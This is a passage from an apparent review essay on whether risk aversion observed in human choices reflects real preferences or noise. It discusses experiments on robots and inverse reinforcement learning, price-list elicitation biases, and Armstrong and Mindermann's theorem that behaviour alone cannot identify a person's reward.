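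This is good evidence that a robot should expect people to choose the stable tower. The benefit of expecting this doesn't depend on why they choose it, because a robot programmed to expect whatever most people had done before would have stayed out of their way just as well.

### A maze, a driving simulator and earlier winnings

A smaller study in an appendix to the paper by Kwon and colleagues is more informative about the cause. Seventeen people played two maze games in which they could see the reward on every square of two grids. They had a 95 per cent chance of being in one grid and a 5 per cent chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each person's path through one game and tested them on that person's path through the other. The prospect-theory model explained the new paths better (p < 0.05).

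The mistakes also went in two directions. Twelve of the 17 gave up a sure 2 points for a 5 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen of the 17 avoided a route that paid 1.6 points with a 5 per cent chance of losing 10, worth 1.1 on average, and chose one that paid 0.9 with a 5 per cent chance of 0.1 more. Exaggerating small probabilities explains both choices, because it makes both the prize and the penalty seem more likely. Concave utility with undistorted probabilities explains only the second. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 12 of 17 would make the first choice about 7 per cent of the time, but at least 15 would make the second only about 0.12 per cent of the time.

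Still, the players had two minutes per game, a limit meant to make exact calculation very hard. Kwon and colleagues say that people used rough calculations and heuristics instead. A player who noticed the large numbers and neglected the 5 per cent would behave in much the same way, and it is debatable whether that is an attitude to risk or a shortcut under time pressure.

Singh and colleagues also tested their model on new behaviour from the same people. Ten participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a simulated car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car carried on, accelerated or braked, each with a probability of 0.3, or changed lanes with a probability of 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After each participant had practised for a minute, the researchers fitted the models to one minute of driving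 and tested them on another.

This comparison was fairer to the noise view than the ones above, because the risk-neutral model also learned what each driver cared about and used the same Boltzmann formula. The two models differed only in the risk envelope. Adding it reduced the error in predicted following distance for all ten drivers, by 2.6 to 22.0 per cent, with an average of about 11 per cent. For speed, the change ranged from a 0.3 per cent increase in error to a 23.1 per cent reduction. On both measures, the error changed least for a driver whom the researchers classed as risk-neutral, who stayed about three car lengths behind the leader, and most for one who stayed about six car lengths behind.

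Risk attitude explains deviations that a different reward could not easily explain. For the most cautious driver, the risk-sensitive and risk-neutral models inferred broadly similar weights for distance, speed and smoothness, yet their predictions differed substantially. When the cars were close together, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted that this driver would brake, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further.

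The fitted envelopes are harder to interpret than the predictions. The cautious driver's envelope put the chance of the leader braking at 50 to 85 per cent, when the true figure was 30. The difference may reflect caution, or a wrong belief formed after a few minutes in a simulator. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment can be read as a test of either known or unknown probabilities. Another driver, whose behaviour the model also predicted 13 to 14 per cent better, had an envelope that put the chance of braking near zero and allowed a wide range of probabilities for acceleration, which is odd for someone who kept slowing down to stay safe.

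Lazzati and Metelli looked at whether people take their earlier winnings into account, which is a different sign of risk attitude. They described to 15 members of their laboratory a game with five moves and four levels. On each move, a player could stay put and collect the level's pay (€0, €30, €100 or €500), give up the pay for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level, or collect double the pay with a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. The participants said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, move number and winnings so far.

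Ten of the 15 players gave different answers at the same level and move when only their winnings had changed. A risk-neutral player with fixed preferences would not do this. Nor would a player who follows the stage-by-stage model of Singh and colleagues, in which money already earned does not affect the choice. Lazzati and Metelli take the result as support for applying utility to the whole return.

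But one wrong answer is enough to put a person among the ten. Of the 33 situations, 30 shared their level and move with at least one other. Suppose a participant ignores her winnings but answers wrongly 3.6 per cent of the time, independently in each situation. The chance that at least one of her 30 answers is wrong is then about two in three, which is the proportion observed. Answers that switch once as winnings grow would be much better evidence for a utility function than answers that merely vary.

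They also compared utility functions by the share of the best attainable expected utility that each participant's strategy lost. The average loss was 28 per cent for a straight line, 13 per cent for a square root and 45 per cent for a square, so the square root, which is risk-averse, seems to fit best. But a square root compresses differences between sums, so it would show a smaller loss even if risk played no part. Someone who faced no risk and always ended up with 72 per cent of the best possible total would lose 28 per cent by the straight line, 15 per cent by the square root and 48 per cent by the square, which is close to the observed losses.

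The participants had also answered eight questions about single gambles, from which Lazzati and Metelli derived a utility curve for each person. These curves were a weak guide to behaviour in the game, with an average loss of 22 per cent, worse than when the same square root was used for everyone. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot carry an attitude from one-off gambles over to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this small game.

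### From a better fit to a cause

Most of this evidence is that one model fits better than another, but the models are not equally flexible. The prospect-theory model has six parameters and the Boltzmann model has one. Data from a single repeated choice are far too limited to determine six parameters. Distorted probabilities with a beta of 0.052, as above, fit the record of 75 safe choices in 100 exactly as well as undistorted probabilities with a square-root value function and a beta of 1.25.

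In the online tower study, Kwon and colleagues also fitted both models to the observed shares and then scored them on those same shares. Once most people had chosen the stable tower, the prospect-theory model was bound to fit better, since it can reproduce such a majority and the Boltzmann model cannot. The very small p-values add little evidence because they appear to come from comparing 30 sampled sets of fitted parameters, not people. The online study had 50 participants, but its test has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches 30 samples.

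Kwon and colleagues call the extra parameters a strength but also a limitation, because a robot with little data could overfit. They reply that both models learned from the same amount of data, but a more flexible model still has an advantage when it is scored on the same choices it was fitted to. The maze and the driving simulator address the concern better because they test the models on new choices. Even there, Singh and colleagues report slight overfitting. When the cars were far apart, their model sometimes predicted that the cautious driver would brake too early.

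Testing a model on new data can rule out overfitting, but it doesn't show why people behave as they do. Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95 per cent, so that stopping was best, and simulated drivers who accelerated anyway. The prospect-theory model also fitted these aggressive drivers, but the Boltzmann model did not. The researchers take this as a sign that their result does not depend on one particular condition. It also means that a good fit is weak evidence of risk aversion, because the model can fit a majority for either action, even if that majority has nothing to do with risk.

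In a related test, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated an agent that was risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, then fitted a value function that could only be one or the other throughout. The learned policy's average distance from the agent's true policy was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for one fitted with the right type of function. But the learned policy still reproduced the agent's most likely path through the grid, so a learner can predict the main course of an agent's behaviour while getting its risk attitude wrong.

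The assumption of known rewards matters just as much. An IRL method normally adjusts the reward to fit the choices, but in the traffic-light study the Boltzmann model had to use the stated fines. It could have matched the majority who stopped at 5 per cent if it had been allowed to add a single number for how much drivers dislike running a red light. Kwon and colleagues accept that their robot must know the rewards and probabilities, and suggest that it can often learn them from experience, for instance by counting how often the tower falls. Counting gives the robot the probabilities, but it would still need to learn how much a person minds the tower collapsing.

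Kwon and colleagues also pooled all participants' answers before fitting their models to the traffic-light and tower choices. If 75 per cent of a group build the stable tower, each member may be choosing it three times out of four, or three quarters of them may always choose it while the rest always gamble. In the second case nobody makes random errors, and the fitted beta measures only how much people differ. Fitting each person separately, as in the maze and driving studies, avoids this ambiguity. It still doesn't show how consistent each person is, because the maze players did not face the same gamble repeatedly.

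## The case that measured risk aversion is partly noise

Experimental economists have recorded many choices by the same person between similar gambles, which the maze study did not do. These choices are often inconsistent. Random errors can bias a measure of risk aversion in one direction as well as make it less precise, so a person with no dislike of risk can look cautious because she answered carelessly.

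### How a price list turns errors into caution

The usual instrument is the price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble, with the riskier one becoming more attractive from row to row. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version in 2002. Crosetto and Filippin (2015), in *A theoretical and experimental appraisal of four risk elicitation methods*, used it with payoffs in euros. The safer gamble pays €4 or €3.20 and the riskier one €7.70 or €0.20. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both gambles and rises by 10 percentage points per row. Four of the ten rows show the pattern:

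| Row | Chance of the higher amount | Expected value, safer | Expected value, riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | €3.28 | €0.95 |
| 4 | 40% | €3.52 | €3.20 |
| 5 | 50% | €3.60 | €3.95 |
| 10 | 100% | €4.00 | €7.70 |

A risk-neutral person takes the safer gamble in the first four rows and the riskier one in the other six. Researchers often just count the safe choices and treat any number above four as risk aversion.

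Suppose this person loses concentration in each row with probability e and then picks at random, so that she gets the row wrong with probability e/2. On average, she loses 4 × e/2 = 2e safe choices in the first four rows and gains 6 × e/2 = 3e in the other six, so she makes 4 + e safe choices in total. If she tosses a coin in every row (e = 1), she averages five. A researcher who assumes constant relative risk aversion would infer from five safe choices that her ρ is between about 0.15 and 0.41, even though her choices don't depend on her attitude to risk.

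In a list where her preferences call for six safe choices, she makes 6 − e on average with the same lapses, and so looks less cautious than she is. In general, someone who should make k safe choices out of ten makes k + (5 − k)e on average. Noise moves the average towards five, so whether the effect looks like risk aversion or risk seeking depends on where the researcher placed the rows.

Other tasks have their own biases. In one, people divide €4 between a safe account and an investment that returns either 2.5 times the stake or nothing, with equal probability. Each euro invested returns €1.25 on average, so a risk-neutral person invests everything, and any mistake she makes looks like risk aversion. Crosetto and Filippin simulated people with known preferences and occasional errors in four common tasks, and found that the direction of the bias in the estimates depended on the task. When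 they gave the tasks to real participants, the results differed between tasks in the same directions, but sometimes by more than in the simulations. Noise therefore seems to account for only part of the disagreement between tasks.

### One population, two lists

Several experiments had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, suspected that these people just make more errors, and that the lists of choices in those experiments made the errors look like caution. They tested this on a random sample of Danish adults, 2,334 of whom completed one list in 2008. About a year later, 1,396 of them completed another. Every gamble paid one of two amounts with equal chances. A risk-neutral person would switch from the safe to the risky gamble after two choices in the 2008 list and after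 five in the 2009 list.

*Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018) gives payoffs for an early-switch list and a late-switch list. With these payoffs, a person with ρ = 0.25, close to the group's later estimate for this population, makes three safe choices in the early-switch list and seven in the late-switch list if she never errs. If she answers half the rows at random, she averages four and six. She then looks more cautious than a careful person with the same preferences in the early-switch list (2008) and less cautious in the late-switch list (2009).

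The data followed this pattern. The researchers measured cognitive ability by how many of 20 visual puzzles each person solved in ten minutes. The correlation between ability and the number of safe choices was −0.073 in the early-switch list and +0.114 in the late-switch list. Among people who took both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084. A real link between ability and the taste for risk should not change sign when the payoffs change.

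The effects are small, however. A test score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.14 fewer safe choices in the early-switch list and 0.14 to 0.2 more in the late-switch list. The study is strong evidence against comparing the risk aversion of groups that differ in how carefully they answer, but much weaker evidence about how much of the average person's caution is noise.

A habit of switching near the middle of any list would pull every count towards five, just as random errors would, so the results from the two lists do not establish that the errors are random. Either way, the shift depends on the layout of the list, so it cannot be part of a person's taste for risk.

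Andersson and colleagues then pooled the lists and estimated a utility curve and the amount of noise together. When their model gave everyone the same amount of noise, people with lower ability appeared more risk-averse. When the model let noise vary with ability, that relation disappeared, and people with lower ability appeared noisier instead. The 2018 paper reported the same result using random variation in the risk-aversion coefficient itself, which avoids a flaw of logit models, where greater risk aversion can lower the predicted share of safe choices. Pooling the two lists reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, so the researchers recommend using both opposed lists and a model that lets noise vary between people.

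Noise can also hide a real relation between ability and risk aversion, so the lack of one in these estimates does not prove that none exists. Another research group chose each question to limit the influence of errors and found a correlation, though its method did not allow for differences in how noisy people's choices were.

### When the choice is not worth the effort

The amount of noise also varies within a person. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, analysed 55 choices by each of 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school. Thirty of the choices came from lists like Holt and Laury's, which start and end with easy rows. The other 25 came from more complex lists, in which the amounts changed from row to row and no row had an obvious choice. Almost 90 per cent of the students never switched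 back and forth within a simple list, but two thirds did within the complex ones.

The model treats attention as something people ration. The probability that a student picks the riskier gamble is

P(risky) = E × P(prefers risky) + (1 − E) × 0.5,

where E is the probability that she makes enough effort to pick what she prefers. E can fall when the task is complex, when little is at stake and when she is tired. The model also lets her risk aversion fluctuate from one choice to the next, and distinguishes the two kinds of noise by their patterns. Fluctuating preferences mostly affect choices that are nearly a toss-up for her, whereas inattention can make her choose a gamble that no degree of risk aversion would justify.

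On the simple lists, the median student almost always made enough effort, and the median estimate of risk aversion (ρ) was 0.68 whether or not the model accounted for inattention. On the complex lists, the median student made enough effort only about 60 per cent of the time, and ignoring inattention inflated the median estimate by about half, from 0.60 to 0.91.

The best evidence for the correction is that it brings the estimates from the two kinds of list closer together. The same students have a median ρ of 0.68 on one kind and 0.91 on the other without the correction, and 0.68 and 0.60 with it. The bias was also largest where the arithmetic of price lists implies it should be, among inattentive students who would have preferred the riskier gamble in most rows.

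Belzil and Jagelka also used their estimates to predict five other choices, each among six gambles. The estimates explained 10 to 13 per cent of the variation in the risk aversion that these choices implied, and on average about twice as much after a correction for inattention. This test is less convincing than it looks, because the correction for each student relies on the same estimate of her risk aversion that is then used as the predictor. Some of the improvement is therefore built in.

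Errors also weaken comparisons between individuals. In 16 datasets in which people did a risk task twice in one session, measurement error made up about half the variance in scores on each of four tasks. A researcher who used such a score to predict, say, smoking would find only about half the true effect, however large the sample. That half refers to differences between people's scores, not to their average risk aversion. Measuring everyone twice can correct the weakened relation but not the bias of a price list, because a list that turns four safe choices into 4 + e will do so both times.

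### Caution from imprecise perception

The demonstrator took a sure $100 over an 80 per cent chance of $130 in 75 of 100 trials. Carelessness alone cannot explain this, because random picks only pull choices towards an even split. If she picked at random half the time, her record is what we would expect from someone who always takes the $100 when paying attention, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Correcting for inattention would then make her preference for the safe option look stronger. Error can explain her caution only if it favours the safe option over the gamble.

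Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people choose between gambles using imprecise mental representations of the options, much as they judge sights and sounds imprecisely. In their account, this imprecision explains both why choices are partly random and why people are more cautious about small gambles than the curvature of utility can account for.

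A simple model shows how this can work. Suppose the demonstrator reads the probability correctly but has only a noisy impression of each amount of money. On a logarithmic scale, her impressions vary around the true amount with standard deviation ν, and the amounts she usually meets vary with standard deviation σ. Because an unusually large impression is probably in part an error, her best estimate lies between the impression and a typical amount. She should therefore shrink the difference between two amounts, keeping only the fraction

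s = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

of their distance on the logarithmic scale. If ν equals σ, then s is one half, and she typically treats $130 as √1.3 ≈ 1.14 times $100. A prize with an 80 per cent chance must be 1.25 times the sure amount to be worth taking, so she usually takes the $100. With ν and σ both at 0.19, which means that her impressions are typically off by about a fifth, she does so in about 75 of 100 trials.

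Nothing in this model represents a dislike of risk, yet the prize would have to reach $156.25 before she took the gamble half the time. That is exactly the threshold for someone who has no other money and values money by its square root. Her existing wealth plays no part in the model, so Rabin's objection to utility curvature does not apply. Khaw and colleagues describe the resulting risk aversion as a perceptual bias, but one that is part of an optimal decision rule for someone with imprecise representations.

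A later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), derives distortions like those in prospect theory from the same kind of noise. It also explains why stake size should matter more when people put a price on a gamble than when they choose between two options.

If imprecision causes caution, people with noisier perception should look more risk-averse. In the Danish data, people who made more errors looked more cautious in one list but less cautious in the other. Belzil and Jagelka likewise found that the direction of the bias depends on the task and on the person's own preferences. But these studies used gambles that differ in several amounts at once, and lapses of attention could mask a perceptual effect. The results therefore count against imprecision as a general explanation, but don't rule it out for a simple choice between a gamble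 and a sure sum.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked whether people behave as if they were risk averse even when they face no risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one example, 90 boxes hold $25 each and 10 hold nothing. The lottery pays the contents of one box drawn at random. Its "deterministic mirror" pays the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Both versions require much the same thought, but anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

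The 184 people in the main experiment made such mistakes in the pattern that prospect theory predicts. In lotteries, they overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, was about 80 per cent as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14 per cent showed them in lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call risk preference is a mistaken response to complexity, meaning the effort of working out what an option is worth.

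The mirror of the demonstrator's gamble would pay 0.8 × $130 = $104 for certain. If she still chose the plain $100 in 75 of 100 trials, risk aversion could not explain those choices.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at or near their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

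He again attributes the apparent prospect theory in mirrors to the bias of price lists. Oprea's participants valued each set of boxes by choosing between it and each amount on a list of rising dollar amounts. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25, and a person answers at random a fifth of the time and correctly otherwise. She will value a mirror worth $2.50 at an average of $4.50, and one worth $22.50 at an average of $20.50. Small chances then look overweighted and large ones underweighted, even though she isn't distorting probabilities. Noisy participants will show this pattern in both lotteries and mirrors, so noise can also produce the correlation between the two.

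Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the result depends on using the median. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the average valuation of mirrors still departs from expected value in the direction of prospect theory, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries are still correlated. He adds that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they received feedback, so one wrong answer is weak evidence of lasting confusion. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends using the median.

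Among participants who understood the questions, many valued mirrors correctly, which the median reflects, while the rest made errors that shift the average. Oprea stresses that about 75 per cent of deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But on a list from $0 to $25, random answers would fall above $2.50 about 90 per cent of the time and above $6.25, the value of a 25 per cent chance of $25, about 75 per cent of the time. So the direction of the errors does not show whether people used a systematic shortcut or just guessed.

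Choices between two options avoid this problem, since guessing can only move them toward an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. George Wu, one of the critics, found that people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones, but treated the corresponding mirrors alike. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices over mirrors and lotteries were nearly identical.

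Simonsohn and Oprea agree that errors can look like prospect theory in some designs and that experimenters have paid too little attention to this. They disagree about how much it affected earlier studies. The critics have the stronger case on this point, because Oprea's design produced many more incoherent answers than those studies did and is therefore a poor guide to how much error they contained. In Oprea's experiment with students and five times the stakes, the pattern for gains and losses was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong. These results still leave a large role for mistakes, but more room for a real attitude to risk than the main experiment did.

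### The preference that remains

Random error cannot account for all the caution people show on simple price lists. It can raise a risk-neutral person's average from four safe choices to at most five. The median student in Belzil and Jagelka's data, with a ρ of 0.68, would make six or seven safe choices. She almost always paid enough attention to choose what she preferred. Whether a student's estimated risk aversion was above or below a row's break-even point explained 75 per cent of the variation in choices on the simple lists, compared with 21 per cent on the complex lists.

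The median student's risk aversion was also stable. Earlier studies had estimated that a person's risk aversion (ρ) fluctuates from choice to choice with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6. Once Belzil and Jagelka allowed for inattention, they estimated a standard deviation close to zero for the median student, but at least 0.22 for a quarter of students. In the Danish sample, age and education were related mainly to noise, but several personality traits still predicted risk aversion when the model allowed noise to vary between people.

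But a stable pattern of choices need not come from a stable dislike of risk, because someone whose perception of money is equally imprecise every day would also be consistently cautious. Imprecision large enough to cause this should also make her waver when two options are close, which the median student rarely did. That may be because a student who sees ten ordered rows together can choose one switching point and keep to it. Belzil and Jagelka assume that every student has a standard utility function, so their model attributes any remaining stable caution to the student's preferences.

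## Why behaviour alone cannot decide, and what must be assumed

Other researchers replace Belzil and Jagelka's standard utility function with different assumptions, but nobody can infer what people want from their choices without such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even with complete knowledge of a person's behaviour.

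### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with her policy π when p(R) = π. To set aside the problem of limited data, they suppose that the learner knows the environment and π exactly. The learner can then predict everything she does and only has to split π into p and R.

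Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

The demonstrator's record of 75 safe choices in 100 is therefore compatible with a love of money, a hatred of money and complete indifference to it. (The theorem is about policies without randomness, but the same proof works for someone who chooses at random in fixed proportions.)

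IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, but this is harmless because it preserves the ranking of policies. Two reward functions may also make the same route optimal in one town, but a learner can tell them apart by watching an optimal driver in enough other towns. When the planner is unknown, more towns need not help, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the driver's behaviour in all of them.

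In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of π given R is a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The learner cannot compute this without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. A researcher who uses the Boltzmann model with a fixed beta assigns one planner a prior probability of 1.

Suppose the learner must act for the demonstrator while knowing nothing about R. The regret of a policy is the best expected return that R allows minus the return that the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for any policy q that the learner might follow:

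max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R).

In other words, some reward function makes q at least half as bad as the worst policy could be. In a single choice with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, which the learner incurs if it takes an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A learner that always takes the $100 could incur this regret. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no rule can guarantee less. A learner with sensible expectations about people may do better than this worst case, but it has to get those expectations from somewhere other than π.

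### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and a natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then construct three absurd pairs that are very simple by this measure:

- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless.
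- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what she does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The person always does what she likes least.

Each pair takes only slightly more code than π itself. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because a program that outputs p and R needs only one more step to output π. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

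A sensible explanation can also be negated without changing the behaviour it predicts. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), which differs only by two minus signs. Suppose (p, R) describes a woman who likes money and is fairly good at getting it. Then (−p, −R) describes her as disliking money and being fairly bad at avoiding it, and a learner that adopted −R would try to keep her poor.

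To complete the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. It also has to settle questions that π leaves open, because people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

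This step is the weakest. A pair can contain more information than π without needing a longer program, because the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might first compute what she wants and then plan how to get it.

The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a language designed for the purpose, the single character 0 could stand for the reasonable pair. They limit their claim to languages in which operations such as negation are short. But even short operations matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of code. If the two minus signs took 12 bits, the original pair would start out about 4,000 times as probable as its negative. In another language the negated pair might be shorter, and a person's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one language to the other.

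Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the planner that always outputs π. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but it should still allow mixtures that use one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest.

### The same caution in the reward or in the planner

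Researchers use rival pairs of reward and planner in earnest to explain risk aversion, though few would take seriously a planner that ignores rewards. Suppose the demonstrator has no other money. One explanation of her caution is that the reward of $x is √x and a risk-neutral planner averages the rewards. Another is that the reward of $x is x, but a risk-averse planner takes the square root of each reward before averaging.

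Both pairs favour the sure $100, and with the same beta they predict the same proportion of safe choices. They also make the same predictions about every other one-off choice between gambles for money, because averaging the rewards u(x) is the same calculation as applying u to the rewards x and then averaging, for any utility function u. More gambles of this type therefore cannot distinguish the pairs, though in decisions with many steps there are limits to how much risk aversion a reward function can represent.

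A learner that acts on the demonstrator's behalf usually keeps the inferred reward and replaces her planner with a better one, so it matters which pair of planner and reward it chooses. It declines the gamble on $130 for her if it inferred the curved reward, but takes it if it inferred the linear one, even though she usually declines.

Whether that would correct a mistake or override her wishes depends on why her planner takes square roots. In Khaw, Li and Woodford's account, someone who perceives amounts imprecisely can be just as cautious without disliking risk. If that is the cause, the square root is an error in reading the amounts and she would presumably welcome the correction, but if the square root measures how much money matters to her, she would not.

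### What restrictions can achieve

The theorem covers every possible planner, including many that nobody believes in, and behaviour can determine much more once a researcher narrows the range. For example, Skalse and Abate proved that the choices of a true Boltzmann demonstrator determine how her reward ranks all policies. A bias can even make the reward easier to infer if the learner knows the planner. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie in opposite directions near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her behaviour does not reveal which one she values more. An optimistic person heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so her first step reveals it. An observer can infer this only if he already knows she is an optimist.

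Armstrong and Mindermann accept that restrictions work but argue that behaviour cannot justify them. They call such restrictions normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible way to act. People infer one another's wants every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take to show that people share many of these assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards beat almost any hand he could hold, but he is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but each explains the call when combined with the matching belief. Evidence other than choices can also help decide between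 such explanations.

An observer who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided he could tell which thoughts were about each. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would also help, but only if the observer assumes that she wants the same things and plans the same way in both situations.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a learner could infer the planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They simulated 12 demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Any move could slip sideways. One demonstrator planned optimally, five had biases such as short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these that followed the Boltzmann formula.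 The bias closest to risk aversion was "underconfidence", in which the demonstrator expected moves to go wrong more often than they did and so took long detours around penalties.

The researchers modelled the planner as a neural network whose layers imitate a standard planning algorithm, and trained it to turn rewards into the observed behaviour. To infer an unknown reward, they adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

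They assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way in every grid. This assumption is not enough alone, because the negated planner also plans the same way in every grid. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In the first, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the second, it was given no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so it started with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

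The score in the table is the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Learner | Average score over 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
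| Learns the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. Yet the learner with neither assumption best predicted what the optimal demonstrator would do after the researchers moved the walls. It predicted 72.4 per cent of her actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for the learner that started from an optimal planner. A model can therefore predict behaviour well while its inferred reward is useless. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better.

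Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners because the network planned only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planning method that assumed the demonstrator was optimal, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from between 86 and 89 per cent to 98.1 per cent. They concluded that the approximation lowered scores by more than learning the bias raised them. This seems right for demonstrators without noise, but the exact method averaged only 71.9 per cent across all 12 demonstrators because it failed badly on some of the noisy ones.

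Learning the planner barely helped when the demonstrator was underconfident and free of noise. The two learned planners scored 86.7 and 88.5 per cent, while a network that assumed optimality scored 88.0. This is probably because a detour around danger still ends at the best square. A learner can score well by identifying that square, without determining whether the demonstrator strongly dislikes the penalty or overestimates her chance of slipping into it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learner could distinguish a strong dislike of bad outcomes from a misjudged probability.

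It also involved no real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that having one planner for every task is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Whether risk attitude is part of what a person wants

If the evidence cannot settle whether a person has a curved reward or a risk-averse planner, a researcher has to decide which parts of her decision-making count as that person's wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, orthodox expected utility theory equates risk aversion with utility curvature. On this view, the curved reward is correct and a learner should copy the caution it produces.

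An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also makes this look too simple. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. Another enjoys each of the first several cups as much as the one before, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a very large gain. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory has to give them the same kind of curved utility function, even though they value coffee very differently and only the second person would want a second cup if a learner offered one.

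Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises a theory that separates the two reasons. Besides utilities and probabilities, a person has a risk function r, which measures how much she cares about benefits that she would get in only some cases. Rank the outcomes of a gamble from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

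REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pᵢ) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs from i = 2 to n.

The person counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by r. The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², she gives proportionally less weight to less likely benefits, and Buchak calls her risk-avoidant.

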